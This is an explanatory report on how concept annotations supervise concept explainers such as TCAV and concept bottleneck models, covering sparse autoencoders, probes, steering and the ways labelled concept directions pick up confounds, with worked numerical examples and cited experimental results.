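# Supervising learned concepts with annotations: what labels fix in concept explainers and concept bottleneck models, and what they leave open

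## Concepts, annotations and the two kinds of system that use them

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the study of how to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. It describes what a neural network does in terms of concepts, which are properties that people have a name for, such as "striped", "red" or "bone spur". The parts of a network don't come with such names, so many methods rely on concept annotations, also called concept labels. These are records, made by a person or another model, of whether or how strongly a concept is present in an example. A radiologist's note that an x-ray shows a bone spur is a concept annotation.

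### From important pixels to named concepts

Earlier explanations mostly pointed to low-level elements of the input, such as the pixels of an image. A saliency map, for instance, shades each pixel by how strongly the network's output depends on it. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) illustrates the limits of this approach with a photograph of a red sports car that a network has tagged "positive". The map highlights the car's pixels, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to the object being a car, being red or being sporty. It is therefore little help in predicting how the network will treat a red bus or a grey sports car.

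This ambiguity misleads people. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each one relied on the picture or the caption. When they showed saliency maps to 50 online workers and asked how important the picture and the caption had been, the workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The test covered only two saliency methods, so it does not show that all of them fail, but it does show that people can look at a saliency map without learning what the network relied on.

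An explanation in concepts aims to supply the missing word: the output depended on "red".

### Layers, activations, classifiers and losses

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list from it, and passes that list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. A layer with 500 units produces 500 activations for each picture, which can be treated as one point in a 500-dimensional space. Pictures that the network processes in similar ways have points near each other in that space.

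A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as pictures into "zebra" and "cab". A small classifier can also sort the activations of a larger network into "striped" and "not striped", and much of what follows depends on this technique.

A training loss is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce this number. It does not determine anything the loss does not measure. Concept supervision fits a concept detector, or a layer of a model, to concept annotations by using a loss that compares its outputs with those annotations.

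*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for degrees. This definition is simple enough to use throughout this report. Under it, an annotation gives the value of a human concept at one input. Supervision is the search for a function that the machine can compute and that returns the same values at the annotated inputs.

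### The two families

A post hoc concept explainer starts from a network that someone has already trained for another purpose, and leaves that network unchanged. In outline:

input → opaque network → extracted concepts → explanation

The analyst runs examples through the network, records the activations at some layer, looks for a pattern in them that goes with the concept, and estimates how much that pattern affects the output. TCAV, introduced by Kim and colleagues, represents each concept as a direction in activation space, called a concept activation vector. The network computes its output without passing through the extracted concepts, which only describe that computation. Marconato and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the extracted concepts carry the same information as the activations. They treat this question of faithfulness as separate from whether an extracted concept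 means what its name suggests, and an explanation can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

A concept bottleneck model puts the concepts on the path to the answer:

input → concepts → answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, though they trace the idea to face-recognition and animal-identification systems from 2009, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. The model has two parts. A concept extractor maps the input, such as a knee x-ray, to scores for concepts such as "bone spur" and "joint space narrowing". A task head then maps those scores to the answer, here a grade for the severity of arthritis. Since the task head receives only the scores, a radiologist who disagrees with one can overwrite it and recompute the grade, which is called a concept intervention. If the task head is a simple weighted sum, the list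 of concept scores and their weights already serves as the explanation.

The choice between the two families depends partly on timing. An explainer suits a network already in use, and the analyst can test for a new concept soon after thinking of it. The builder of a bottleneck model has to choose the concepts and obtain the labels before training, although the finished model needs no labels to run.

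### What an annotation looks like

The loosest form is a set of examples. To define "striped" for TCAV, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second pile of random photographs for contrast. Nobody writes down what "striped" means, so the pile of pictures is the whole definition. It can be small. In a test on the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, and this was enough to find that "arms" mattered more to the network's "dumbbell" output than the other concepts they tried. (An earlier visualisation of a dumbbell neuron had shown an arm holding the weight.)

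Bottleneck models usually need more systematic annotation, with a value for every concept on every training example. Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, labelled with 112 yes/no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. The original labels were noisy, so the researchers replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. These labels describe the species in general and may be wrong for the bird in a particular photograph.

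The knee x-rays have ordinal clinical grades instead. Radiologists scored each of ten features, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space, on an ordered scale, so the label records how severe a feature is as well as whether it is present. Each image has its own grades, so two knees with equally severe arthritis can have different ones.

A region mask is an annotator's outline of where a concept appears in an image. Network Dissection, a 2017 method, compares these masks with the regions where a single channel of a network is active, and uses the overlap to match the channel to a concept.

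Finally, an annotation can be text. A written description can replace examples in specifying a concept, and a language model can do the labelling. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, still class models with machine-made labels as supervised, because the labels come from outside the model during training and fix what each concept should be. Text can also be added after learning, as in *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models that first learns patterns from a model's activations without labels and then names them in a separate step.

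### Why not let the network find its own concepts?

That last procedure is tempting because labelling is laborious. Sinha and Zhang describe a spectrum between annotation, which gives control over the concepts and trust in them but takes a lot of human labour, and learning without labels, which scales easily but leaves users to work out what the concepts are. If users could do this reliably, there would be little reason to collect labels.

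*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a set of data without labels, using one internal number for each factor. Suppose that every picture in a collection shows a disc, and that two independent factors, size and brightness, determine the picture completely. A method might describe each disc by those two numbers, or by "size plus brightness" and "size minus brightness". If both factors follow bell curves of equal width, the mixed numbers, suitably scaled, are also independent and follow the same bell curves. They account for the pictures exactly as well as size and brightness do, even though people have no word for either of them.

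The theorem extends this beyond bell curves to any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix these factors so that every new number depends on every old factor, yet leave the distribution of the factors, and hence of the pictures, unchanged. A method given only the pictures therefore has no basis for choosing the factors with names over a mixed version.

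Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem covers arbitrary data and arbitrary methods. Real data may have structure that a method with the right built-in assumptions could exploit, so learning without labels might still work in practice. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image collections whose true factors were known, with 50 random starting points for each setting. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Adding the strength of the method's penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. When settings that had done well on one collection were used on a different one, they did at least as well as a random choice 59.3% of the time. Identifying the good models required labels, which these methods are meant to do without.

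These were simple images and 2018 methods. Newer work mostly assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders apply this assumption to language models by rewriting a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and measured how many the autoencoders recovered. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the right assumption can succeed on suitable data, as Locatello and colleagues had allowed. The results on real language models are harder to dismiss,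 because autoencoders with key parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high score of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a feature is meaningful.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues report a more favourable result. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of turning up again in another run. Many turned up nearly every time. A smaller group almost never did, and these features contributed little to the reconstruction and responded mostly to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Much of what these methods find is therefore stable, but a feature that recurs across autoencoders may still not match a person's concept. *A Framework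 for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) similarly argues that detectors trained without labels pick out what is important to the model, which people may or may not be able to interpret.

Prototypes are another substitute for labels. A prototype network such as ProtoPNet, from 2019, classifies a picture by comparing its patches with stored patches from training images, and explains the result as "this looks like that". This is appealing because a reader can look at both patches. But Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the network can rate two patches as similar when they don't look alike to a person. They took a photograph in which the network had correctly matched a stored bird's head to the head of the bird, and added noise too faint to see. The network then matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity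 score than before, and still named the right species.

The second experiment is more worrying than the first, which used deliberately crafted noise that can fool most neural networks. The researchers compressed the training images of half the species as JPEG files, as might happen when data come from several sources. When they removed the compression from test images of those species, similarity scores fell sharply, though the two versions look almost identical. The "this looks like that" explanation did not show that compression mattered.

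Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on prototype models and found related complaints throughout about prototypes that land on the background, have no clear human meaning, or match parts that people consider dissimilar. Using a newer underlying network does not solve these problems by itself. In the examples in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), the original ProtoPNet design on a recent vision model responds mostly to areas outside the object, although later designs do better. *Diverse by Design* (2026) still adds a training penalty to keep prototypes off the background.

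Koh and colleagues tested the effect of concept labels on one dataset, the knee x-rays. They tried to read the ten clinical concepts out of the activations of an ordinary network and of a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts under constraints intended to make them interpretable. The average error was 0.68 for both, so the constraints gave no improvement. A bottleneck model trained on the labels had a much lower error, about 0.53.

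Marconato and colleagues agree that there is no more direct way to steer a model towards the intended concepts than supervising them with annotations, but they call supervision "no panacea". The usual check on a supervised concept is concept accuracy, which is how often the predicted concept matches its annotation on examples held back from training. Users need alignment, which here means that the machine's concept responds only to the human concept of the same name, and in a way that a person can anticipate. This technical sense is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. Koh and colleagues use concept accuracy to estimate alignment, but caution that a model that relies on accidental correlations can score well on a skewed test set. Marconato and colleagues consider the measure insufficient, in part because of leakage, in which a predicted concept carries information that the true concept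 does not contain.

Labels fix the value of "red" only on a finite collection of photographs. If most of the red things in that collection are sports cars, a detector of red and a detector of sports cars will return nearly the same values, and both will have high concept accuracy for "red". Matching the labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector has learned what "red" means.

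## How post hoc explainers turn labelled examples into concepts

A post hoc explainer must turn a set of labelled pictures into something measurable inside a network that was never trained on those labels. The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), by Kim and colleagues. Many related methods share its outline and differ in one or two steps.

### TCAV step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output.

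1. Collect pictures of striped things (the positive examples) and random pictures (the negative examples). They need not come from the data that trained the network.
2. Choose a layer, run every picture through the network and record the activations. If the layer has m units, each picture x becomes a list of m numbers, f(x).
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It places a flat boundary in the activation space, with the striped pictures on one side as far as possible.
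4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary (its normal), pointing towards the striped side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV, written v.
5. For each zebra picture, work out how the network's zebra score h would change if the activations moved a tiny distance ε along v.
6. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

The quantity in the fifth step is a directional derivative:

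S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here ∇h is the gradient, a list of how fast h rises with each activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The final score is then:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Suppose a layer has only two units and the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photograph, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1), so S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. For a second photograph, the gradient is (1, −2), so S = −1.0 and the same change would lower the zebra score. If S is positive for 73 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.73. The TCAV score counts only signs, so a barely positive photograph counts as much as a strongly positive one, and 0.73 doesn't mean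 that stripes account for 73% of the output. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the sizes of the S values instead.

Any two sets of pictures yield a direction, even sets picked at random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures as negatives. They then use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5, which they take to mean no relation to the class. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. With 500 runs, though, an average only slightly above 0.5 can pass, so the test removes unstable directions but gives little information about how much a concept matters.

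CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, point in similar directions. To separate such concepts, an analyst can replace the random negatives with pictures of the related concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures for stripes. The resulting "relative" CAV points towards whatever distinguishes stripes from the other two textures.

### Checking TCAV against a known answer

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, on which saliency maps had done poorly. For each class, they made one CAV from the pictures and another from the captions with all other pixels shuffled. They compared the TCAV scores of four networks with how well each network classified pictures without captions.

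All four networks still recognised cabs without captions, and in all four the picture had a higher TCAV score than the caption. For cucumbers, the networks trained on less reliable captions did better on pictures without captions, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with their performance. This is good evidence that the score can track what a network uses, but it comes from two classes and four networks, and a caption is much easier to separate from a picture than most concepts are from each other.

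In two standard classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, TCAV linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras, as expected. It also linked "female" to aprons. Neither network had "female" among its classes, so reading the list of classes would not have led anyone to look for this link.

### Single filters and combinations of filters

Many image networks are convolutional: each layer contains filters, and each filter produces a map of where in the picture it responds. These maps allow a more direct use of annotation, because an analyst can lay them over region masks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images with annotations for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each filter they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The area above the threshold is the filter's mask M,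 which they compare with the annotated mask L for each concept:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This "intersection over union" is the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one covers, with both areas summed over the whole collection. Identical masks score 1. Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, a low threshold that two masks of 100 pixels each pass if they share 8 pixels.

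They also asked online workers whether the automatic labels described the patches a filter responded to most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the collection had few words for what early filters respond to. A filter that responds to something outside the annotated vocabulary scores badly even if its meaning is clear.

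In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether it makes sense to name single filters. They randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a mixture of all 256 original ones. The rotation loses no information, and the rest of the network can undo it and produce the same outputs. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. The original filters therefore match human concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do.

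*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises three objections to Network Dissection. Even the best matches that Bau and colleagues display reach an IoU of only 30%, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, and a match does not show whether removing the unit would affect how the network deals with the concept. The last objection is the most serious. TCAV at least estimates an effect on the output, but Network Dissection has no corresponding step.

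Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, start from a counting problem: a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene, so the network must represent at least some concepts by combinations. They learn a weight for every filter in the layer and predict the concept's mask from the weighted sum:

M(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

The bracketed term is 1 wherever filter k's activation is above its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the formula reduces to the single-filter method. The list of weights represents the concept much as a CAV does.

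In AlexNet, the learned combination outlined a concept at least as well as the best single filter for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the last. For some colours it did up to four times as well. In detecting whether a picture contained a concept, performance levelled off at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. Filters also contributed to several concepts. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. These results are consistent with the rotation experiment if single filters carry a recognisable part of a concept but seldom all of it.

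### When a straight boundary is not enough

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate examples of a concept from the rest. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) shows why this assumption can fail even in a network that works well. For example, a classifier of tigers, zebras, lions and cows might place the four animals at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, which is all the classifier needs, but no straight line can separate the tigers and zebras from the lions and cows. The network therefore has no single direction for "striped", even though it keeps striped and unstriped animals apart.

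Their remedy replaces the linear classifier with a kernel classifier, which judges a new point by how close it lies to positive and negative examples. The part of the activation space that it assigns to the concept is the concept activation region. It can have any shape and can consist of separate islands, such as one for tigers and one for zebras. A region has no single direction along which to take a derivative, so Crabbé and van der Schaar count instead:

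TCAR score = (number of class examples whose activations fall in the region) / (number of class examples)

They tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The region classifiers recognised concepts in new examples more accurately than linear ones, above all in the later layers. The researchers then correlated each score with the true share of a class that shows the concept:

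| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Among other mistakes, TCAV associated American crows with yellow wings. But this comparison favours TCAR's concept regions, because TCAR estimates how often a concept is present in a class, which is what the true share measures. TCAV estimates whether more of the concept would raise the class score. The two estimates can differ without either being wrong, since a network might represent the wing colour of every crow without using it to classify them. Regions detect concepts better here, but these correlations do not show that they describe more accurately what the output depends on.

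### The same recipe in language models

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of activations for each. Given passages labelled as having or lacking a concept, an analyst can fit a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to those activations. The probe computes σ(h · w) for an activation list h, and training adjusts the direction w until the result matches the labels. Alain and Bengio introduced these linear concept vectors in 2016, and Kim and colleagues developed them further, according to *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025). A simpler method, difference in means, subtracts the average activations of passages without the concept from those of passages with it.

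Analysts also use these directions for steering, adding a multiple of w to the activations during generation so that the concept appears in the text. Steering tests whether a direction influences the output.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared labelled directions with sparse autoencoders. It drew sets of 500 concepts from published descriptions of autoencoder features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly stood for it. The labelled methods had 144 short texts per concept, half of them positive. Detection was measured by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random positive text above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). For steering, another language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

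| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained with labels for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Much of the autoencoders' trouble with detection came from the feature descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to pick the feature instead, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The high scores need some discounting, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Choosing better features did not improve steering, and the probe, nearly the best detector, steered worse than the autoencoders. A direction that separates examples well may therefore have little influence on what the model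 writes. This may also apply to CAVs, which come from the same kind of classifier as the probe.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this test underestimated autoencoders. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches after filtering out rare tags and features with little effect on the output. For several of the forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining that had scored about 0.6 in AxBench. Prompting still worked better, and the method did not steer a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, well. Part of the improvement probably comes from testing only concepts that closely matched a feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had sampled theirs from the published list. The features were learned without labels, but the improvement also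 depended on users' tags to identify the useful ones.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes trained on labelled examples work better with autoencoder features than with the activations themselves, particularly when labels are few or poor. The study covered 113 sets of labelled text, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. It used validation data to choose the best method for each task, first from ordinary probes trained on activations, then with autoencoder probes added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, autoencoder probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them brought no average gain when examples were scarce, classes unbalanced or labels wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language,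 autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests probes and autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. With a real language model, nobody knows which concepts the model uses, so the labels could be the wrong standard for judging an autoencoder. Labelled probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) The best autoencoder reached about 0.88.

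*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) points out that the comparison between probes and autoencoders is somewhat uneven. A probe is trained on the label and can combine every dimension of the activations, while an autoencoder has to isolate a feature without any information about which property will be tested. In that physics model, a probe predicted the error in a reconstructed angle with an AUROC of 0.925, and no single autoencoder feature passed the tests for the same property. The probe's result shows that the information is present in the activations. But a probe can't be used to discover a concept that no one thought to label, and an autoencoder is still the more natural tool for that.

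Naming autoencoder features with labels after training combines the two approaches, but among tens of thousands of features, some will fit almost any set of labels by chance. Korznikov and colleagues picked the features that differed most between positive and negative texts and trained a probe on them. Here too, the autoencoders with randomly frozen parts nearly matched fully trained ones, with accuracy gaps of only 0.001 to 0.07.

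In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) therefore add a second test for image models. They match features to annotations, then show the model pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and check whether the matched features switch on or off as they should. Larger autoencoders tended to match the annotations better but respond less reliably when the attribute changed.

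### What the analyst gains

TCAV lets the analyst choose the concepts, so Kim and colleagues could use the signs doctors look for to test a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a sight-threatening eye disease, from 0 to 4. At grade 4, the signs that matter to doctors had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant one had a low score. At grade 1, the network also responded to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. TCAV could show her the problem in terms she used, but it doesn't provide a way to correct the model.

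None of this requires retraining the network, and the labels can be cheap, since the texts in AxBench cost less than a cent per concept to generate. A few examples can be enough, as in the dumbbell test, but too few can cause overfitting. Fong and Vedaldi found 133 concepts for which their weighted combination of filters classified pictures less well than a single filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Of these concepts, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples, and the weights had overfitted to accidents of those few pictures.

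The analyst can also test the result by measuring the classifier on held-out examples, repeating the fit with new negatives, or steering. Kim and colleagues also suggest sorting unrelated pictures by how closely their activations align with the CAV, which takes only a minute. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the example CEOs wore suits. The significance test would not catch an unintended feature that all the positive examples share, because its 500 runs change only the negative examples.

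## Why a labelled direction can stand for something else

The labels in a post hoc explainer are used only to train the concept detector, which can also learn to detect anything else the positive examples share. The "CEO" direction, for example, may partly represent pinstripes.

### Examples that share more than the concept

Suppose a layer has only two units. Stripes add 1 to the first activation, grass adds 1 to the second, and nothing else affects either. Many of the analyst's striped pictures show zebras outdoors, so 80% of them contain grass, against 20% of the unstriped pictures that serve as negatives. The average activations are then (1, 0.8) for the striped pictures and (0, 0.2) for the others. Taking the difference in means as the CAV gives:

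v = (1, 0.8) − (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.6)

This direction is about 31 degrees off the stripes axis. If the score for a class such as "meadow" depends only on grass, its gradient is (0, 1), so S = 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for every picture (0.51 if v is scaled to length 1). S is positive for every meadow picture, so the TCAV score for stripes is 1.0, although stripes have no effect on the class score.

A linear classifier can do better here because the examples include striped things without grass and grass without stripes. The boundary with the widest margin between the two groups uses the stripes axis alone. If the activations are noisy, stripes no longer separate the groups perfectly, so the classifier also gives some weight to grass as extra evidence. If grass appeared in every striped picture and in no other, the labels would fit both axes equally well, and no method could tell from the labels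 which axis the analyst meant.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how much real CAVs depend on such companions of a concept. They used the image classifier ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, with 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each. For "horse", for example, they trained an ordinary CAV, collected the pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as containing one, and used these false positives as the "horse" examples for a second CAV. Averaged over all the concepts, the second CAVs classified pictures of the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary CAVs and 50% for guessing.

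The two CAVs for a concept also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" was only 0.44. Some of the similarity between a concept's two CAVs follows from the design, because the first CAV chose the examples for the second. The second CAV's accuracy is harder to explain this way, because it had no true examples of the concept.

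In another test, the researchers replaced the background of each test picture with a random image that lacked the concept, and the accuracy of ordinary CAVs fell from 83% to 55%. Part of the drop may have occurred because an object pasted into an unrelated scene looks odd. But maps of the regions that raised each score also suggested that the CAVs used the surroundings. Stretches of road raised the score for "car", and the upper corners of the picture often raised the score for "building", probably because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

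The directions did carry some of the intended meaning. Moving the activations towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, while the scores of most other classes rose near 50% of the time.

Several remedies change how the CAV is fitted. Pattern-based CAVs, which for yes/no labels are simply the difference in means, resist noise better than classifiers do. Other CAVs are trained to match region masks, so that the score comes from the object itself. Pooling adds up each channel's activations over the whole picture, which prevents a CAV from depending on position. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared the accuracy of each method on original and replaced backgrounds:

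| Method | Original | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Region masks | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Classifier with pooling | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Region masks with pooling | 0.73 | 0.61 |

None of these solves the problem. Region masks help most on the new backgrounds, but they reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures and suit only concepts with an outline. More examples improved the classifiers but not the difference in means, which in the worked case would still be (1, 0.6) with a million pictures if the percentages of grass stayed the same.

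Matched negatives address the cause. If grass is as common in the negatives as in the positives, the second entry of the difference becomes 0, but the analyst has to think of grass first. An analyst who has labels for both concepts can instead train their directions to be further apart. In the worked case, if half the pictures are striped, the grass direction is (0.6, 1), only 28 degrees from the stripes direction. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) trains CAVs with a penalty on directions that are not at right angles, while keeping each one pointed towards its own concept. Steering with the resulting CAVs could add or remove a concept without affecting correlated ones. The method assumes that the network stores the two concepts at right angles.

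### Other examples, layers and samples

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) kept the scene-classification network and the method fixed and changed only the labelled pictures. For each of 32 concepts common enough in both the ADE20k and Pascal datasets, the researchers trained one CAV on each dataset. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was only about 0.08, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

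Two CAVs with a low cosine can still mean the same thing, because a layer has so many dimensions that many directions can separate a small set of examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a perfect split of the training pictures for all 148 of their concepts. Changing the collection has a more serious effect on the explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained each class by a weighted sum of concepts. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, but with Pascal they were plaything and road. When they applied Network Dissection, 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels from the two collections, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

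The researchers suspect differences in what the collections contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. They recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few collections have concept labels.

The choice of negatives can change a CAV's meaning even when the positives stay the same. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained CAVs in a melanoma-detection network for signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. Accuracy was only 50–65% with random images as negatives, but rose to 60–75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. With these labelled negatives, however, the CAVs for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. Nicolson and colleagues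 suspect that the shared negatives caused this, because two CAVs that point away from "no vessels" may both largely mean "vessels".

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. The scores still looked reasonable with either set of negatives, and irregular signs had high scores for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. An analyst who checked only whether the explanation made medical sense would probably have accepted it.

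A CAV's effect also depends on the layer. In a network trained on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, moving towards "cross" raised the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lowered it in the next, although CAVs for shapes were more than 93% accurate in both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that CAVs in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers consists of a linear part and a part that repeats exactly with each step along the CAV, which is unlikely in a trained network. Severe conflicts were uncommon in a network trained on ordinary photographs, where at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite effect to the rest in 14% of the combinations of concept and class. The researchers advise testing several layers, which exposes a conflict but doesn't show which layer's result is correct.

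Position can also become part of a CAV's meaning. If the stripes in the examples are always on the left, the CAV stands for "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues deliberately made such CAVs to test whether a network treats the two sides of a picture differently. When the shared position is accidental, randomly flipping the example pictures reduces the problem. For dark borders around skin photographs, flipping improved the CAVs' accuracy, though they still responded mainly to some sides of the picture.

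Finally, CAVs vary with the random sample of negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random negatives, and confirm this on images, tables, text and image–text models. The TCAV score often doesn't stabilize in the same way, because it counts only the sign of each picture's S. When S is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can flip that sign, however many negatives there are. Averaging the scores of several runs does reduce the variance, in proportion to the number of runs.

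Wenkmann and Garreau found that the difference in means was the most stable type of CAV for a given amount of computing time. Their analysis does not cover what a CAV stands for. In the worked case, extra negatives only make the difference in means a more precise estimate of (1, 0.6).

### Information the network contains but doesn't use

A CAV can also fail by matching its label perfectly but having no effect on the output. An explanation must therefore be faithful to what the network uses as well as aligned with the label. In the worked case, a CAV of (1, 0) is perfectly aligned with stripes but gives S = 0 for the meadow class, which doesn't depend on stripes. The confounded CAV (1, 0.6) does affect the meadow score, but its label wrongly attributes that effect to stripes. A causal test, which changes the activations and measures the output, would pass the confounded CAV because it checks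 only whether a direction has an effect, not what the direction means.

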